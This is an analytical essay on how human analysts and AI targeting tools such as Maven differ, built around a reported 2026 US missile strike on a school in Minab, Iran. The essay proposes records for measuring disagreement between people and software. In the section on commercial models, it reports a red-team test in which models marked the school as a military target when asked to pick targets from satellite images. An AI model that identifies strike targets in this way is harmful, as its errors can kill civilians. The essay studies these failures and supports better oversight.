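A limited search found only one published comparison between analysts and Maven's recognition models. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's models were trained mostly on desert scenes, and their success rate fell in other environments. The summary gives no separate figure for snow.

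These accuracies do not show how often the analysts and the software disagreed. If both had judged the same 100 objects, their errors could have overlapped completely, partly, or not at all.

| Out of 100 objects | No shared errors | Independent errors | As many shared errors as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Maven wrong, analysts right | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Analysts wrong, Maven right | 16 | 10 | 0 |
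| Error consistency | −0.30 | 0 | 0.44 |

The published figures are consistent with both the first and last columns. In the first column, at least one of the two, the analyst or Maven, is right about each object, so a team that always knew which to believe would make no mistakes. In the last column, Maven is never right when the analyst is wrong, so it is useful only for its speed.

The summary also omits what counted as a correct identification and how many false alarms either side raised. Two detectors that each find 60 percent of the tanks can differ greatly in how many other objects they mark with yellow boxes, and each extra box is more work for an analyst who has to check them all.

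The 60 percent figure is now more than two years old, and CSIS reports that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since 2024. The same search found no later test of analysts and Maven on the same images. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares other AI models with people on a different task, working out where outdoor photographs were taken. The best model had a median error of 37 kilometres over 6,000 photographs, while top players of the geography game GeoGuessr had a median error of 151 kilometres in earlier matches. Because the players worked from different pictures and could move around in the scene, the comparison only suggests that the model is better at locating photographs, and it can't show whether the model and the players found the same places hard.

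### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars, a conflict-monitoring group, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

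The school stood on land that had belonged to a neighbouring Iranian naval base until 2015. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that the school also had a website and appeared under its own name on online maps.

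According to officials quoted in the press, at least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the people who planned the strike never saw the analyst's note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

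The site therefore kept its old classification as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Before the war, staff at US Central Command entered it into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. This part of the account comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to the press anonymously.

The Pentagon has not released its report on the Iran school strike. In October, officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. For now, the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

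| Question | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Was the building a school? | Satellite images, a website, online maps and the identities of the dead | Established |
| Did the US strike it? | A preliminary Pentagon inquiry, described by several news organisations, and a UN investigation | Well supported, though the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Had an analyst noticed the change? | Officials' accounts of a note from 2019 | Reported |
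| Did the old classification enter Maven? | Accounts from people involved in the investigation | Reported |
| Did anyone carry out the optional check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting? | Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but not necessarily in this way | Unknown |
| Did software or a person recommend the site for the first day? | It went into Maven as a potential target and came out as a recommended one | Unknown |
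| Did a recognition model misread an image of the school? | No public evidence that one examined such an image | Unknown |

### Did Maven nominate the school?

Whether Maven nominated the site depends partly on what "nominate" means. If it means finding a new target in an image, Maven probably did not, according to the best account, because the site was already in the military's records as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If it means choosing which known sites to hit first, Maven may have done so, but public accounts don't show whether its software ranked the site or staff ranked it using the software.

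Other sources describe the sequence differently. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites a preliminary assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. He also quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and blamed "human error in wartime". According to The Decoder, earlier reports said Claude, Anthropic's language model, had suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. No public account identifies the school as one of Claude's suggestions.

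In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

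The accounts from March and September can both be right. Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while its users wrongly assumed that it was also performing a check. That would resemble an error of omission.

### Where the readings differed

The clearest difference in interpretation was between an analyst who saw that the site had changed and a database entry that still classified it as military. People had made that classification years earlier, before the site became a school. When the entry appeared in Maven, a user could easily have mistaken that old human judgment for a current finding, as happened with the "F-14" tag on the Vincennes.

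The known failure was therefore in transferring a human interpretation to a shared record. Nobody has shown that an algorithm misread the school. Better image recognition might have caught the mistake if someone had applied it to a recent picture and compared the result with the database, but a more accurate tank detector would not have helped.

Old images alone don't explain the error either. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, at least a year after the walls and play markings became visible. Either nobody looked at them closely, or those who did failed to recognise what they saw, or they recognised it but their correction was not passed on. Each would need a different remedy, and the public record does not show which happened.

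Time was also short, with US forces hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets. People involved in the investigation said Maven had condensed much of that work into several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians by about 90 percent, reducing the number at Central Command from ten people to one. No member of those teams reviewed the site. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

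Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said it had already caught some anomalies. The Decoder reports a proposal to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Either check might have flagged the school. Their value depends on how many false alarms they raise, and Palantir has published no figures. Old data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

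### Commercial models and images of the same site

Whether a general-purpose AI model would have noticed the school is a separate question. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov gave models from several companies real satellite images of the Minab site and asked them to identify military targets.

The images were taken in 2024 and 2025, long after the wall was built. The models returned point coordinates or boxes, and some requests limited them to three targets. The researchers counted the school as marked if a point fell inside its outline or a box covered it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

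NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69 percent) when given plain requests. The 95 percent interval is about 51 to 82 percent. That was double the rate of any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked the school, though with 32 trials each, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent.

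The intervals describe how consistently a model answers questions about this one site. They do not measure how often it would mark a different school, or one further from a base. Thirty-two answers about one site contain much less information than one answer about each of 32 sites.

The score also combines what a model recognises with whether it will mark targets. A model that identified the school and did not mark it would score zero, but so would a model that declined to mark any targets. Across all the satellite tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses, while the newer Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Between xAI's older and newer Grok models, the rate fell from 44 to 13 percent. Opus 4.5 can't have marked the school often, but that doesn't show it was better at recognising schools. In Wen's terms, the models may have differed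 in action, interpretation or both.

The scoring rule could also have counted answers that did not single out the school, because a model that drew one large box around the whole compound would get the same mark as one that drew a small box around the classrooms. The wording of the request matters too, because asking for military targets suggests that the image contains some. Satellite images of the site appeared in the press after the strike, so a model trained on recent news might have recognised the place without working out what the buildings were.

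Despite these problems, the test shows that the models clearly diverge. On the same images, whether the school appeared as a target depended largely on the supplier. The test does not measure how people and models differ, because no analysts labelled the images. Nobody knows how many analysts would have marked the school given only the same images and request, so the 69 percent result may be far worse than theirs would have been, or not as much worse as it looks.

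Anthropic told reporters that the results were "not acceptable" and that the examples clearly broke its rules. It said that it bans users who do this and had begun work on further safeguards before Vals published. It also said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. Vals states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in US military workflows. The Pentagon has access to versions of some models that the researchers could not test.

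The test provides no evidence about what caused the February strike. According to CSIS, the language models in Maven work on text and on detections made by other software. No public report describes Claude examining an image of the school. The results are more relevant to what happens when a military changes suppliers. The Pentagon has been removing Anthropic's models from its systems after a dispute over terms of use, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply theirs for classified networks. If these models ever interpret images for Maven, replacing one with another could change which buildings appear as targets, even if the sensors, analysts and rules stay the same.

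### What a military would have to record

To measure how people and machines differ in operational use, a military would need five pieces of information about each image or object: the machine's first label, the person's independent reading, the time each took, the final decision, and what later turned out to be true.

Comparing the two readings requires the software's unedited label, along with its confidence score and the model version. The analyst has to record their own reading before the label appears on the screen. They should use their own words as well as the system's categories, since a fixed list may have no entry for what they see.

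Recording analysts' independent labels shows how often they switch to Maven's answer after seeing it. In an invented example, analysts sort 200 frames into "military" and "civilian" before they see Maven's answers, and match it on 160. After seeing the answers, they switch on 30 of the other 40, so their final labels match Maven's on 190 frames. A log of only the final labels would show 95 percent agreement and 10 conflicts, but not the 30 switches. Another unit could have the same 95 percent agreement because its analysts reached the same answers alone. If Maven was right on 18 of the 30 switched frames, its advice corrected 18 errors and introduced 12.

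The time a person takes to approve a label helps to show whether they examined the image. A two-second approval may be reasonable for a tank in an open field, but a unit that approves every label that quickly is probably not checking them. Approval times would also show how much time the machine saves once human review is included, which the Air Force's DASH planning trials did not fully report.

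The hardest information to obtain is what each object actually was. Units often check only after a strike, so they learn much less about the objects they decided to leave alone. A fair record would include follow-up on a random sample of both, and on some frames in which the software marked nothing. Someone outside the unit should determine what was there, because people who have just approved a target are poor judges of whether they were right.

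The Minab case suggests adding a sixth entry for the source and date of each existing label. If a target's record had shown "classified by an analyst before 2015" beside "Revolutionary Guard facility", a reviewer would have had a reason to ask for a newer image. The record would also have needed a link to the 2019 note.

Independent readings take time, but perhaps less than one would expect given the pace of the campaign. If an analyst needed ten minutes to examine recent images of each site, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Ten minutes is a guess, and some sites would need far longer. Routine detections are much more numerous, but a random sample of them would be enough to estimate how often people and the software disagree.

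### Whether any rule requires such records

Maven must handle at least two of the five items, since it displays the machine's labels and lets people validate them. CSIS's description does not mention whether Maven stores both the machine's version and the person's, or whether analysts record a reading before they see the label. Internal or classified rules may require some of this, so the records may exist without a public description. They would supply much of the data for the regular checks on drift that the National Academies found missing in 2022.

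Public debate has focused on who approves a strike. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) argues that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the tools that already help people select and validate targets. A person's approval is easy to log, but it does not replace an independent reading of the sensor data.

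International measures are even looser. A UN resolution passed in December 2025 encourages states and others to discuss military AI. Chatham House thinks a binding agreement is unlikely soon, and recommends that militaries develop their own rules and consider how to monitor malfunctions. If the software was not at fault at Minab, as Palantir maintains, a log limited to malfunctions would not have included that incident.

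The House version of the annual defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing its Minab report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. The Senate's draft calls for the release of that report and other investigations into civilian harm. These investigations could explain individual strikes that went wrong, but they would not show how often analysts and software disagreed about the other targets, including the more than 13,000 that the US military struck in the first 38 days of the war.
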